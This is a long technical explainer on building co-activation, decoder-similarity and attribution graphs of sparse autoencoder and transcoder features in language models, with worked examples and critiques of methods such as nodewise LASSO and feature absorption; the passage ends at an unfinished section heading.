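# Co-activation and Attribution Graphs of Sparse Features in Language Models

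## Sparse features and the parts of a feature graph

A language model computes with long lists of numbers called activations, and a single position in such a list rarely represents one recognisable thing. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what computation a trained network performs, often deal with this by training a second, simpler network to re-express the activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature may be active on text about China, another on text about capital cities. A feature graph has an edge between two features if they have some measurable relation, such as being active on the same words or one helping to activate the other. Researchers draw these graphs partly in the hope of finding groups of features that work together as a component of the model, which they could remove or swap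 for another. The main question about these groups is whether they are components in that sense, and the answer depends a good deal on how researchers build the graph.

### The residual stream

The usual kind of language model, a transformer, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector, the embedding, and a stack of layers then modifies that vector. Each layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several heads, which move information from one token to another. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each token separately: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number (a "neuron") through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. If $x_l$ is the vector at some token before layer $l$, then

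$$x_l^{\text{mid}} = x_l + \sum_h \text{attn}_{l,h}(x_l;\ \text{this and earlier tokens}), \qquad x_{l+1} = x_l^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}_l(x_l^{\text{mid}}).$$

Both parts add their output to the existing vector, so the vector at any depth is the embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. A layer "reads" from the stream by a linear projection and "writes" to it by addition. Since only addition happens between layers, multiplying the output weights of one layer by the input weights of a much later one gives the strength of the direct connection between them, which the paper calls a virtual weight. One MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a fifty-layer model, a hundred times as many neurons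 have written to the stream as it has dimensions, too many for each to have its own. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token.

### Superposition

A model's neurons make poor nodes for a graph because many of them respond to several unrelated things. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain these mixed responses by supposing that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, and gives each feature a direction almost at right angles to the others. They trained tiny networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. The networks kept only the two most important features when the features were always active, but stored more of them, at angles to one another, when the features were rarely active.

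The drawback is interference, where an active feature makes its neighbours look slightly active too. Sparsity limits the interference because two rare features seldom occur together, and a nonlinear function can filter out small false signals. A neuron in such a network responds a little to every feature whose direction partly aligns with its own, so it appears to have several meanings. The experiment used small networks and synthetic data, and its authors say it is unclear how much of it carries over to real models, but it gave people a reason to look for the hidden directions.

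### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to rebuild a model's activations at one place from a few active features. Given an activation vector $x$ with $n$ entries, it computes

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $f(x)$ has $M$ entries, one per feature, and $M$ is much larger than $n$. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder vector $e_i$, the direction that feature $i$ reads from. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its decoder vector $d_i$, the direction it writes when active. The number $f_i$ is the feature's activation on the token at hand, so the SAE approximates $x$ by a sum of decoder vectors, each scaled by its activation, with most of the activations at zero. Training minimises

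$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda S(f),$$

where the first term is the reconstruction loss, $S$ penalises activity, and $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity is worth. The two terms pull against each other: for a fixed number of features, fewer active ones generally means a worse reconstruction.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used the standard ReLU function for $\sigma$, which turns negative numbers into zero, and the L1 penalty for $S$, which adds up the activations. L1 has a side effect. It charges for the size of an activation as well as for its presence, and so it pushes genuine activations below their proper values. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, instead count the active features directly (the L0 penalty) and give each feature its own threshold $\theta$:

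$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = z \text{ if } z > \theta, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Suppose the input to $\sigma$ is 3 when the feature is present and 0.4 when it is not. A plain ReLU lets the 0.4 through as a false positive. Lowering the bias by 0.5 removes it but also cuts the 3 to 2.5. A JumpReLU with threshold 0.5 removes the 0.4 and leaves the 3 unchanged. Neither the jump nor the count of active features supplies a usable gradient for the threshold, so training uses a gradient estimate that depends on how often inputs land in a narrow window around $\theta$. Another design, TopK, keeps the $K$ largest inputs and zeroes the others. On the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open Google model, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK ones at the same sparsity. The threshold matters for graphs because it determines when a feature counts as active,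 and therefore which features count as firing together.

### Transcoders, within a layer and across layers

An SAE feature's activation measures how much of $d_i$ the activation vector contains at a given place in the model and on a given token, but not how that amount got there. Tracing its origin is difficult because thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, lie between an SAE feature before an MLP and one after it, so the influence of the earlier feature on the later one changes with the input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that affects a feature after the MLP on one input. That input alone is not enough to tell whether English surnames would have had the same effect, or whether the Polish feature sometimes fires without affecting the later one.

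Their remedy is the transcoder. It has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE but a different target: it takes the input of an MLP layer and learns to predict the layer's output. With $TC(x)$ for that prediction and $z(x)$ for the feature activations, the loss is

$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - TC(x)\|^2 + \lambda\|z(x)\|_1.$$

A transcoder feature thus detects a pattern in the MLP's input and contributes part of the MLP's output, so it can represent a step of computation. When transcoders replace the MLPs, the direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one on the same token is the earlier feature's activation times the inner product $d_{\text{earlier}} \cdot e_{\text{later}}$. Only the activation varies with the input. Transcoder features also seem about as easy to interpret as SAE features. In a blind comparison of 50 random features of each kind, Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern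 in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) extends the idea over the whole depth of the model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, let each feature read from the stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$a^{l} = \text{JumpReLU}(W^{l}_{\text{enc}}x^{l}), \qquad \hat{y}^{l} = \sum_{l'=1}^{l} W^{l'\to l}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{l'}.$$

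The reconstruction loss is the squared difference between $\hat{y}^l$ and the true MLP output $y^l$, summed over layers. The sparsity penalty is $\lambda\sum_{l,i}\tanh(c\,\|W^l_{\text{dec},i}\|\,a^l_i)$, where $W^l_{\text{dec},i}$ concatenates all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ and $c$ is a constant. Because tanh levels off, a strongly active feature adds hardly more to the penalty than a moderately active one. A CLT gives a simpler graph because it can use one feature that writes to many layers where per-layer transcoders need a chain of near-copies, each activating the next. The model itself may use the chain, though, and training does not require either kind of transcoder to compute the output the way the model does.

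CLTs also need a lot of memory and compute, since the number of decoder weights grows with the square of the number of layers. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released SAEs and transcoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, but CLTs only for the two smallest. (It calls features "latents", as much of the literature does.) Many of its transcoders include a skip connection, a linear map from the MLP's input to its output, which leaves the sparse features to account for the nonlinear part of the layer's behaviour.

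### What goes into a graph

Building a feature graph requires deciding which features become nodes, what an edge measures, which text to measure it over, and what to leave out. Two graphs of the same model on the same prompt can differ greatly depending on these decisions.

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) study prompts such as "The capital city of China is" in Gemma 2 2B, using an SAE with 16,384 features at each layer. Their nodes are the features that rank among the five most active at some token of the prompt. An edge joins two features in adjacent layers whose activations rise and fall together across the prompt's tokens. They then discard every feature that fires on more than 1% of the tokens in a large corpus (an activation density above 0.01). They treat each remaining connected component, a set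 of nodes joined to one another and to no others, as a candidate group.

Given the same prompt, the method of Ameisen and colleagues would start with nodes for all active CLT features, the input tokens, the likely output tokens, and whatever the CLT failed to reconstruct. The edges measure contributions between nodes, and the method prunes nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.

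A density cut removes common features regardless of what they do. Deng and colleagues report from preliminary tests that switching off these features makes the model's text incoherent, so the groups that survive the cut leave out features the model needs. Pruning by influence keeps common features that matter for the output being explained, but it can drop those that matter only for other outputs.

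### Four kinds of edge

There are four common ways to decide whether an edge joins two features. The same pair, such as a "China" feature and a "capital city" feature, can be linked under one method but not another.

A co-activation edge records whether two features fire together. Suppose, with invented figures, that in a million tokens the China feature fires on 1,000, the capital-city feature on 2,000, and both on 50. Chance alone would produce about 2 shared tokens, so the link looks strong by that comparison. But it looks weak when measured by overlap, because both features fire on fewer than 2% of the 2,950 tokens where at least one does. The result also depends on whether co-activation is counted by token or by sentence. In "The capital city of China is", the two features may fire on different words and so share the sentence but no token. Deng and colleagues compare activations token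 by token, and in their graphs the China features and the capital-city features fall into separate groups although the prompt activates both. Co-activation has no direction, and it can arise from a common cause as easily as from one feature influencing the other.

Decoder similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two decoder vectors, $d_i \cdot d_j / (\|d_i\|\|d_j\|)$. It measures how similar the directions are that the features write to the residual stream, and computing it requires no text. A China feature and a Nigeria feature might have high decoder similarity because both represent countries, even if few sentences mention the two together. China and capital city often appear together in text, but their features might still write in quite different directions.

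A virtual weight is the inner product of the earlier feature's decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector, $d_{\text{China}} \cdot e_{\text{capital}}$ if the China feature is in the earlier layer. For a CLT, one first sums the decoder vectors for all the layers in between. The weight is the amount by which one unit of China activation would raise or lower the input of the capital-city feature on any prompt. Because it doesn't depend on the prompt, it can be large even between two features that never fire together on real text. Such interference weights play no part in what the model does. A large weight may also mean that the later feature duplicates the earlier one rather than that the two are steps in a computation, and McDougall and colleagues use the same quantity to find these duplicates.

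An attribution edge measures how much a source feature contributes to its target on one prompt. It equals the source feature's activation times a weight, $A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $w$ includes the virtual weight and the routes through attention heads, with attention patterns held fixed. If the China feature has activation 4 and the weight is 0.5, it contributes 2 to the input of its target. On a prompt about Peru it contributes nothing. Word order also matters, because each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In "The capital city of China is", a capital-city feature that fires on "city" can't receive anything from a China feature that fires two words later. The attribution graph may then show no edge between the two, only an edge from each to some later feature that raises the logit for "Beijing".

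### Ablation and steering

None of the four edges shows by itself what would happen if a feature were absent, so testing this requires an intervention. Ablating a feature means setting its activation to zero while the model runs, and steering with it means setting the activation to some other chosen value. Both involve computing the features, changing the ones of interest from $f_i$ to $f_i'$, decoding, putting the result back into the model and running the later layers. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a "cats" feature, which should make the model's reply lean towards cats when its activation is raised.

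How one puts the result back makes a difference. Deng and colleagues replace the model's activations with the SAE's altered reconstruction, so whatever the SAE had failed to rebuild disappears along with the ablated feature. The alternative is to change only the chosen contributions,

$$x' = x + \sum_i (f_i' - f_i)\,d_i,$$

which leaves the rest of $x$ as it was. The size of the change is a choice as well. When they amplify a group, Deng and colleagues raise each feature by a set fraction of the highest activation they had observed for it, and they tune that fraction. Ameisen and colleagues often go past zero and give a feature the negative of its original activation. To measure the effect one can check whether the top answer changes, or compute the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after, a number that is zero when the two distributions agree and grows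 as they part.

### What would make a group a module

Here, a module is a group of features that acts as a unit when one removes, amplifies or exchanges it. A cluster in a graph is at most a candidate module. Deng and colleagues look for several properties that work well as tests for groups from any kind of graph.

The features in a group should have a coherent meaning. This is hard to establish because the labels usually come from another language model, which is given the texts that activate each feature. For prompts about Spain, no group contained a feature whose label mentioned Spain. A group that represents China should also appear again, mostly unchanged, when the prompt asks for China's currency.

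Intervening on a group should also have a predictable kind of effect, not just a large one. Almost any group will disturb the output if it is big enough, so a high KL divergence alone is weak evidence. Ablating the China group should leave a model that still names capitals, but not Beijing. Exchanging it for a Nigeria group, by ablating one and amplifying the other, should yield Abuja, and also exchanging the capital-city group for a currency group should yield the naira. The damage should be local, so that a model without its China group can still translate "love" into French.

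Calling a group of features a "unit" raises a further difficulty, because the group's effect may differ from the sum of its members' individual effects. The decoder adds the features' vectors, but *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) points out that the layers after it need not respond additively. Effects can reinforce one another, cancel, or depend on which other features are present. For example, if two features each suffice to produce "Beijing", removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, but removing both changes it. The paper therefore retains or removes different subsets of a chosen set of features on the same prompt, holding everything else in the activation fixed, and compares the responses. A group could pass every test above even if testing its members individually gave no sign that it would.

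## Co-activation graphs within one layer

The least compute-intensive way to look for candidate modules is to run a large body of text through a model and record which features of one SAE fire together. All the features of one SAE describe the same activation vector, so none can act on another during the same pass through the model. When two fire together, the cause is the text, the earlier layers, or how training shaped the SAE.

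### From text to a graph

The first step is to choose a unit of text, such as a single token, a sentence or a block of several hundred tokens, and a threshold above which a feature counts as active. Let $X_{u,i}$ be 1 if feature $i$ is active somewhere in unit $u$, and 0 otherwise. The matrix $C = X^\top X$ holds the co-occurrence counts. $C_{ij}$ is the number of units in which features $i$ and $j$ are both active, and $C_{ii}$ is the number in which $i$ is active.

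Raw counts mostly reflect how common the features are, so researchers normalise them. Jaccard similarity divides the number of units that contain both features by the number that contain at least one:

$$J_{ij} = \frac{C_{ij}}{C_{ii} + C_{jj} - C_{ij}}.$$

The phi coefficient makes a comparison with chance. For $N$ units in all,

$$\phi_{ij} = \frac{N C_{ij} - C_{ii}C_{jj}}{\sqrt{C_{ii}(N-C_{ii})\,C_{jj}(N-C_{jj})}}.$$

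This is the ordinary correlation coefficient for two variables that take only the values 0 and 1, and it is zero when the features fire independently.

Suppose that one feature is active on 100 of 10,000 tokens and another on 80, and that they share 60. At least one is active on 120 tokens, so the Jaccard similarity is 60/120, or 0.50. Chance alone would produce 0.8 shared tokens, and phi comes out at about 0.67. Both measures rate this pair as closely linked, but they can also disagree, as two more invented pairs show:

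| Tokens with first feature | Tokens with second feature | Shared | Jaccard | Phi | Overlap coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 60 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 1.00 |

The two features that fire on 5,000 tokens each are unrelated, but their Jaccard similarity is still 0.33 because Jaccard doesn't correct for chance overlap. In the last pair, a specific feature fires only where a general one does, as a "Tuesday" feature might with a "day of the week" feature. The overlap coefficient divides the shared count by the smaller of the two totals, so this pair gets the highest possible score. Its Jaccard similarity is close to zero, so a Jaccard graph is poorly suited to finding hierarchies.

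Many pairs of features share a few units by chance, so researchers next remove weak edges, either by applying one cutoff to the whole graph or by keeping only each feature's strongest neighbours. The graph may then split into connected components. Alternatively, spectral clustering uses eigenvectors of a matrix built from the scores to place strongly linked features near one another in a few dimensions, then divides them into clusters. Researchers set the number of clusters in advance, and the method returns that many even if the data has a different number of natural groups.

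### Groups that share a passage

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, ran 50,000 documents from The Pile, a large mixed collection of text and code, through Gemma 2 2B, with an SAE of about 16,000 features at layer 12. They took at most four blocks of 256 tokens from each document. A feature counted as firing if its activation exceeded 1, and two features co-occurred if both fired anywhere in the same block. This criterion is loose because the two features can fire on different tokens in the block.

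They then clustered the features with five scores: Jaccard, phi, the overlap coefficient, the Dice score and the simple matching coefficient. Dice is $2C_{ij}/(C_{ii}+C_{jj})$, which always ranks pairs in the same order as Jaccard. Simple matching counts the units where the two features agree, including those where both are inactive. In principle, this makes it nearly useless for rare features, because the pair in the first row of the table would score 0.994, and would still score 0.982 if the two features shared no tokens.

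All five scores yielded a cluster of features for code and mathematics. Li and colleagues call such clusters "lobes", by analogy with the brain. When they used phi and two clusters, the other lobe covered English prose. With three clusters, the prose lobe mostly split into one for short messages and dialogue and another for long scientific papers. Li and colleagues labeled the lobes by running 10,000 documents and noting which lobe had the highest proportion of its features firing in each block.

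The clustering did not use the features' decoder vectors, so Li and colleagues could test whether features in the same lobe also write in similar directions. They also clustered the features by decoder similarity and measured the mutual information between the two sets of labels, which is how much knowing one set reduces uncertainty about the other. They then trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its decoder vector and tested it on held-out features. Phi gave the best match on both tests. Its mutual information was 954 standard deviations above chance, as measured with shuffled labels, and its classifier accuracy was 74 standard deviations above chance, as measured with random decoder vectors.

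These figures clearly show that a relation exists, but they don't measure how strong it is. With thousands of features, even a loose match would be many standard deviations from chance. Part of the relation may also come from the SAE, because features that write in similar directions often read from similar directions, so the same activation vector tends to activate both. Two or three lobes that follow document type are also far too coarse to be swappable modules, such as a group of China features that one could replace with a group of Nigeria features.

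### Groups that share a token

Groups are smaller when the features must fire on the same token. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom (2024), in *Compositionality and Ambiguity*, built these same-token graphs for Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small. They scored pairs of features by Jaccard similarity and raised the cutoff until the largest connected component had at most 200 features. In Gemma, so many features fired together on the token that opens every text that this method gave a very high cutoff, so they excluded such special tokens.

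Most features were isolated, with no edges. Many pairs fired together less often than they would if they were independent, and some fired together more often. Clarke and colleagues repeated the measurement for GPT-2 Small SAEs with 768 to 49,152 features. In larger SAEs, the rate of co-occurrence was lower and the clusters were smaller. The number of isolated features depends partly on the arbitrary limit of 200, but the fall in the co-occurrence rate does not.

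Several clusters had a hub-and-spoke shape, with one feature linked to all the others. One cluster of eight features in layer 0 of GPT-2 Small had a hub and a spoke for each day of the week. The hub fired most strongly on "Tuesday", so its top examples made it look like a second Tuesday feature. But when it fired together with any day's spoke, the token was a day name without a leading space, such as "Friday" at the start of a string, which is a different token from "Friday" inside a sentence.

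In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, another cluster fires on the word "of" after a quantity. Its hub is a "one of" feature, and its spokes include "some of" and "all of". When both of these spokes are active, the text tends to read "most of". As the balance shifts from "some of" to "all of", the wording moves from "many of" towards "almost all of". The features combine as one would predict from their separate meanings.

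In a cluster for the word "how", the features instead correspond to different uses, such as degree ("how difficult this is") and questions ("how did you meet?"). Several fire weakly when the use is unclear, because they represent competing readings of the same word. Jaccard edges don't distinguish this cluster from a group of features that jointly express a quantity, although that group is a much better candidate for a module.

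Clarke and colleagues found these cases by looking through clusters for interpretable ones, so it is unclear how typical they are. They also did not intervene on the groups. Some of the combining may come from the SAE rather than the model. They suggest that a small SAE might have to represent a red circle with a "red" feature and a "circle" feature, while a larger one could have a single "red circle" feature. The model's computation would be the same in both cases, but only the small SAE's graph would have an edge between "red" and "circle".

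### A graph of one subject

Features for punctuation, formatting and common phrasing can crowd out more interesting features in a graph. Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, therefore choose the features before computing the edges. They use the textbook *Concepts of Biology* as their text and take their features from SAEs with about 65,000 features each at layers 20 and 21 of a Gemma model.

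The filter compares each feature's activity on the biology book with its activity on two other textbooks, one on world history and one on physical geology. It removes features that hardly respond to the biology book, then ranks the rest by how much more active they are there than in the other two and by how concentrated their activity is in particular parts of the biology book. An automated judge then reviews the top 30,000. For each feature, it receives a description, example sentences from all three books, and the chapters and subchapters where the feature fires. It checks whether the described concept is visible in the examples, whether the concept belongs to biology, and whether it fits biology better than it fits the other two books.

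A feature is present in a sentence if its highest activation there exceeds a threshold set from the feature's scores across the corpus. It is present in a paragraph, subchapter or chapter if it is present in at least one of its sentences. Winnicki and colleagues compute Jaccard similarities between features at each of these four levels and keep each feature's strongest neighbours within its layer.

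To check the result, they compared the graph with the book's chapters. They divided the graph into groups and measured how well these matched the grouping of features by the chapter in which each mainly fires. They also computed the share of total edge weight that joins features with the same main chapter, and the ratio of the average distance within chapters to the average distance between them. A lower ratio means tighter grouping.

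| Unit of co-occurrence | Match with chapters (scaled mutual information) | Edge weight within chapters | Distance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 2.005 | 0.870 | 0.828 |
| Paragraph | 2.190 | 0.811 | 0.781 |
| Subchapter | 1.109 | 0.575 | 0.849 |
| Chapter | 0.995 | 0.230 | 0.983 |

The scaled score can exceed 1, so it is useful mainly for comparing rows. Counting by chapter recovers chapters worst because a single sentence is enough to make a feature present in a whole chapter. Many features are therefore present in many chapters, and even unrelated pairs have high Jaccard similarity.

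A bigger problem is that the filter uses chapter information. Winnicki and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that they did not use chapter labels for the layout or clustering. But the filter favours features that concentrate in a few subchapters, and the judge's input includes chapter titles. If every surviving feature fired in only one chapter, no two features from different chapters could fire in the same sentence, and all the edge weight would fall within chapters, however the model organises biology. The real filter is less strict, but it biases the scores in the same direction. A fairer test would leave location out of the filter, or choose features on one biology textbook and measure the graph on another.

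Even a clean result would be hard to interpret, because the words of a textbook also cluster by chapter. "Alveoli" and "trachea" appear together in the chapter on breathing, so a graph of word counts would link them without any language model. One would have to compare the feature graph with this word graph to learn anything about the model.

An automated step also proposes a short label for each edge, based on sentences where both features fire and sentences where only one does. One edge joined a feature described as "yellow" to one for national parks. The sentences where both fired were mostly about Yellowstone, so the link had nothing to do with colour. An edge can therefore reveal a misleading feature description, whether or not the groups are modules.

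### The companion transcoder graph

Winnicki and colleagues pair this graph with a directed one that runs from layer 20 to layer 21 through a transcoder with about 16,000 features. Each transcoder feature $k$ has an encoder vector $r_k$ and a decoder vector $w_k$. An SAE feature $a$ in layer 20 supports transcoder feature $k$ if its decoder vector $d_a$ points along $r_k$, and $k$ supports an SAE feature $b$ in layer 21 if $w_k$ points along $b$'s encoder vector $e_b$. For a passage $q$, the weight of the edge from $a$ to $b$ is

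$$F_{ab}(q) = \sum_{i \in q}\sum_k g_{i,a}\,[d_a \cdot r_k]_+\; t_{i,k}\;[w_k \cdot e_b]_+\; g_{i,b}.$$

Here $t_{i,k}$ is the activation of transcoder feature $k$ on token $i$, each $g$ is 1 if the SAE feature is active on that token and 0 if not, and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. An edge therefore needs an active source, an active target and at least one active transcoder feature that connects them. If the two products are 0.5 and 0.4 and the transcoder feature has activation 3, one token adds 0.6 to the edge.

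This is stronger evidence of a connection than co-occurrence, but the weight does not measure how much the source contributed, as an attribution edge would. The formula uses only whether the source is active, so a source with activation 1 gets the same weight as one with activation 10. A source can also get credit for a transcoder feature that other sources mostly activated. The formula discards negative products, so the graph cannot show one feature suppressing another. Winnicki and colleagues describe the edges as a readable explanation, not a claim about the model's unique causal structure, and propose replacing the weights with attribution-based ones.

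Even a single sentence can produce too many edges to read, so they merge features into supernodes. They take candidate groups from a tree built on the features' text descriptions, and merge a group only if no active edge joins two of its members. The features in a supernode therefore have similar descriptions, but may play different roles in the sentence.

### Links that come from a shared cause

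The textbook graph is a good example of a general weakness of correlation. If a "lung" feature and an "oxygen" feature both fire because the passage is about breathing, they correlate although neither has any particular connection to the other. The arithmetic is simple. Let

$$A = C + \varepsilon_A, \qquad B = C + \varepsilon_B,$$

where $C$ and the two noise terms are independent and each has variance 1. $A$ and $B$ then each have variance 2, and their covariance is 1, the variance of the $C$ they share. Their correlation is $1/2$.

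Partial correlation measures what is left when $C$ is held fixed:

$$r_{AB\cdot C} = \frac{r_{AB} - r_{AC}\,r_{BC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AC}^2)(1-r_{BC}^2)}}.$$

$A$ and $B$ each correlate with $C$ at $1/\sqrt{2}$, so the numerator of their partial correlation is $1/2 - 1/2 = 0$. Once $C$ is known, only the two noise terms remain, and they are independent. A graph of correlations would have edges between all three variables, while a graph of partial correlations would have only $A$–$C$ and $B$–$C$.

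The correction works only if $C$ is among the variables. If the SAE never learned a feature for breathing, the link between lung and oxygen stays. Holding a variable fixed can also create a link. Suppose two unrelated features each make a third likely to fire. On the tokens where the third is active, the second is more likely to be active when the first is not, so the two seem to exclude each other.

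### Nodewise LASSO and its null

With tens of thousands of features, no one can compute every partial correlation reliably from a limited sample. Nodewise LASSO gets round this by solving a separate regression for each feature. It predicts feature $i$'s activation on each token $t$ from those of the other features, with a penalty on the size of the coefficients:

$$\min_{\beta}\ \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big(f_{t,i} - \sum_{j \neq i}\beta_{ij}f_{t,j}\Big)^2 + \lambda\sum_{j\neq i}|\beta_{ij}|.$$

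The penalty sets most coefficients to exactly zero, and the features with nonzero coefficients become the neighbours of $i$. In the example above, a regression of $A$ on $B$ and $C$ would give $B$ a coefficient of zero, because $B$ doesn't help predict $A$ once $C$ is known. *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* proves that, for normally distributed data and a sparse graph, this procedure finds the right neighbours as the sample grows. SAE activations are zero on most tokens, so they are far from normally distributed and the guarantee doesn't apply.

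Null calibration provides another check on the edges. It shuffles each feature's activations separately across the sample, which preserves each feature's frequency and range of values but removes all relations between features. Any edges the graph method finds in the shuffled data are therefore false. Comparing edge counts with and without shuffling over many samples gives an estimate of how many edges in the original data are genuine.

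In a preliminary trial on Gemma 2 27B, requiring an edge to appear in at least two samples greatly reduced the number of edges expected by chance. The trial used an SAE with about 131,000 features and 30 samples of web text. Candidate neighbours were first selected by correlation, and an edge was kept only if each feature's regression included the other feature. There were 204,609 edges in at least one sample, against about 196,000 expected from the shuffled data, so nearly all of those could be noise. There were 57,047 edges in at least two samples, against 1,981 expected. Only 302 edges appeared in all 30 samples.

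Those 302 edges joined 227 features. The largest component had 98 features and mixed several themes. A few components of five to nine features were more coherent, such as one for possessive pronouns and one for forms of "to be". Most of the very small ones looked like duplicates. These groups are mainly grammatical, unlike concepts such as "China" or "capital city". The trial used only one shuffle per sample. Stability across samples of the same corpus also doesn't show that the edges would hold on other text.

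*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* (ICML 2026) applies an estimator of this kind to general web text and a biology corpus called WMDP-bio. It reports sparse, modular graphs that are stable under resampling and often link features with related meanings. Neither decoder similarity nor plain correlation explains the graphs well, so they seem to contain information that the simpler kinds of edge miss. Some of the structure appears in both corpora and some in only one, so it can't all be a fixed property of the model. Related meanings alone also don't show that a neighbourhood would act as a unit if someone removed it.

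The same regression can link features in different layers. Deng and colleagues correlate activations over the tokens of a single prompt instead of a corpus. Both approaches, like all those above, take the SAE's features as given.

### Splitting and absorption

A larger SAE often has several features where a smaller one has a single feature, which is called feature splitting. If these features are near-duplicates that fire on the same tokens, they form a tight cluster in the graph that reflects only the SAE's spare capacity. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026), a study of vision models, treats features as potentially redundant when their Jaccard similarity to the closest sibling exceeds 0.5. About 1,700 features exceeded this threshold in an SAE on one model, and about 700 did in an SAE on another. According to the paper, it is hard to distinguish highly similar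 features from truly redundant ones automatically.

Duplicate features also cause problems for nodewise LASSO. When two features carry the same information about a third, the regression may select either one, and which one it selects can change from sample to sample. A real link may then fail a stability test because its selections are split between the two duplicates.

Other splits produce features that never activate on the same token. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one feature in a Gemma 2 2B SAE for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". No token starts with both, so a token-level graph has no edge between these two halves of the same concept. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found that, in general, an SAE feature corresponds to at most one concept, but a concept spreads over many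 features. It also found that steering with one feature usually affects many concepts, so a clean correlation between a feature and a concept is weak evidence about what an intervention would do.

Absorption, the main subject of Chanin and colleagues' paper, is more damaging to a graph because it removes true edges. It happens when one feature implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S". An accurate SAE would activate both features on "short". But the sparsity penalty is lower if the "short" feature includes the "starts with S" direction and the general feature stays inactive. If the two directions are at right angles and decoder vectors have length 1, two features with activation 1 give an L1 penalty of 2. A single feature that points along their sum reconstructs the input just as well with an activation, and therefore a penalty, of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41.

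Chanin and colleagues first showed this in a toy model with four true features at right angles in 50 dimensions. When all four fired independently, an SAE with four features recovered them perfectly. They then let feature 1 fire only when feature 0 did, keeping feature 1's frequency at 5% and feature 0's at 25%. The SAE's version of feature 0 now fired only when feature 1 was absent, and its version of feature 1 output the sum of both features' directions. The SAE still represented the two unrelated features perfectly.

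One of the true features never occurs without the other. Their Jaccard similarity is 0.2 and their phi is about 0.40. The SAE's versions fire on 20% and 5% of inputs and never together, so their Jaccard similarity is 0, their phi is about −0.11, and the co-activation graph treats them as mutually exclusive. Nodewise LASSO cannot restore the missing edge between them, because it uses the same activations.

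The same thing happens in real models. At layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that fires on most tokens starting with "S" but not on "short", where a feature for that word fires instead. The "short" feature's decoder vector has about a fifth of the main feature's alignment with the "starts with S" direction, but the feature fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount along that direction. Ablating the "short" feature sharply reduced the model's ability to name the first letter. When they first removed the "starts with S" direction from the feature, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and concluded that changing an SAE's size or sparsity is unlikely to eliminate it.

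*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* also gives a theoretical explanation for splitting and absorption. It derives them from conditions that any optimal solution to the SAE's training problem must meet, without assumptions about the data. If that is right, better training alone would not remove them. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) studied co-occurrence more generally, using synthetic data and its own training algorithm, which recovered the true features only when their co-occurrence stayed below a critical threshold. An SAE is thus most likely to get wrong the features that often occur together, which are the ones a co-activation graph is meant to find.

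One of Clarke and colleagues' clusters covers the number words from "two" to "ten" but not "one". The SAE has a feature for "one", but it rarely fires with the others, and they suggest absorption as a possible reason. They find that co-occurrence falls in larger SAEs, which they take as a sign that features become more independent. Absorption could also contribute to this fall, because a larger SAE has room for more specific features, each of which can stop a general one from firing.

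Absorption has the opposite effect on the decoder vectors. The two true directions in the toy model are at right angles, but the decoder vector of the SAE's feature 1 points along their sum, so its cosine similarity with that of the SAE's feature 0 is about 0.71. A graph based on decoder similarity would therefore link these two SAE features, which the co-activation graph separates.

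## Linking features across layers by correlation and decoder similarity

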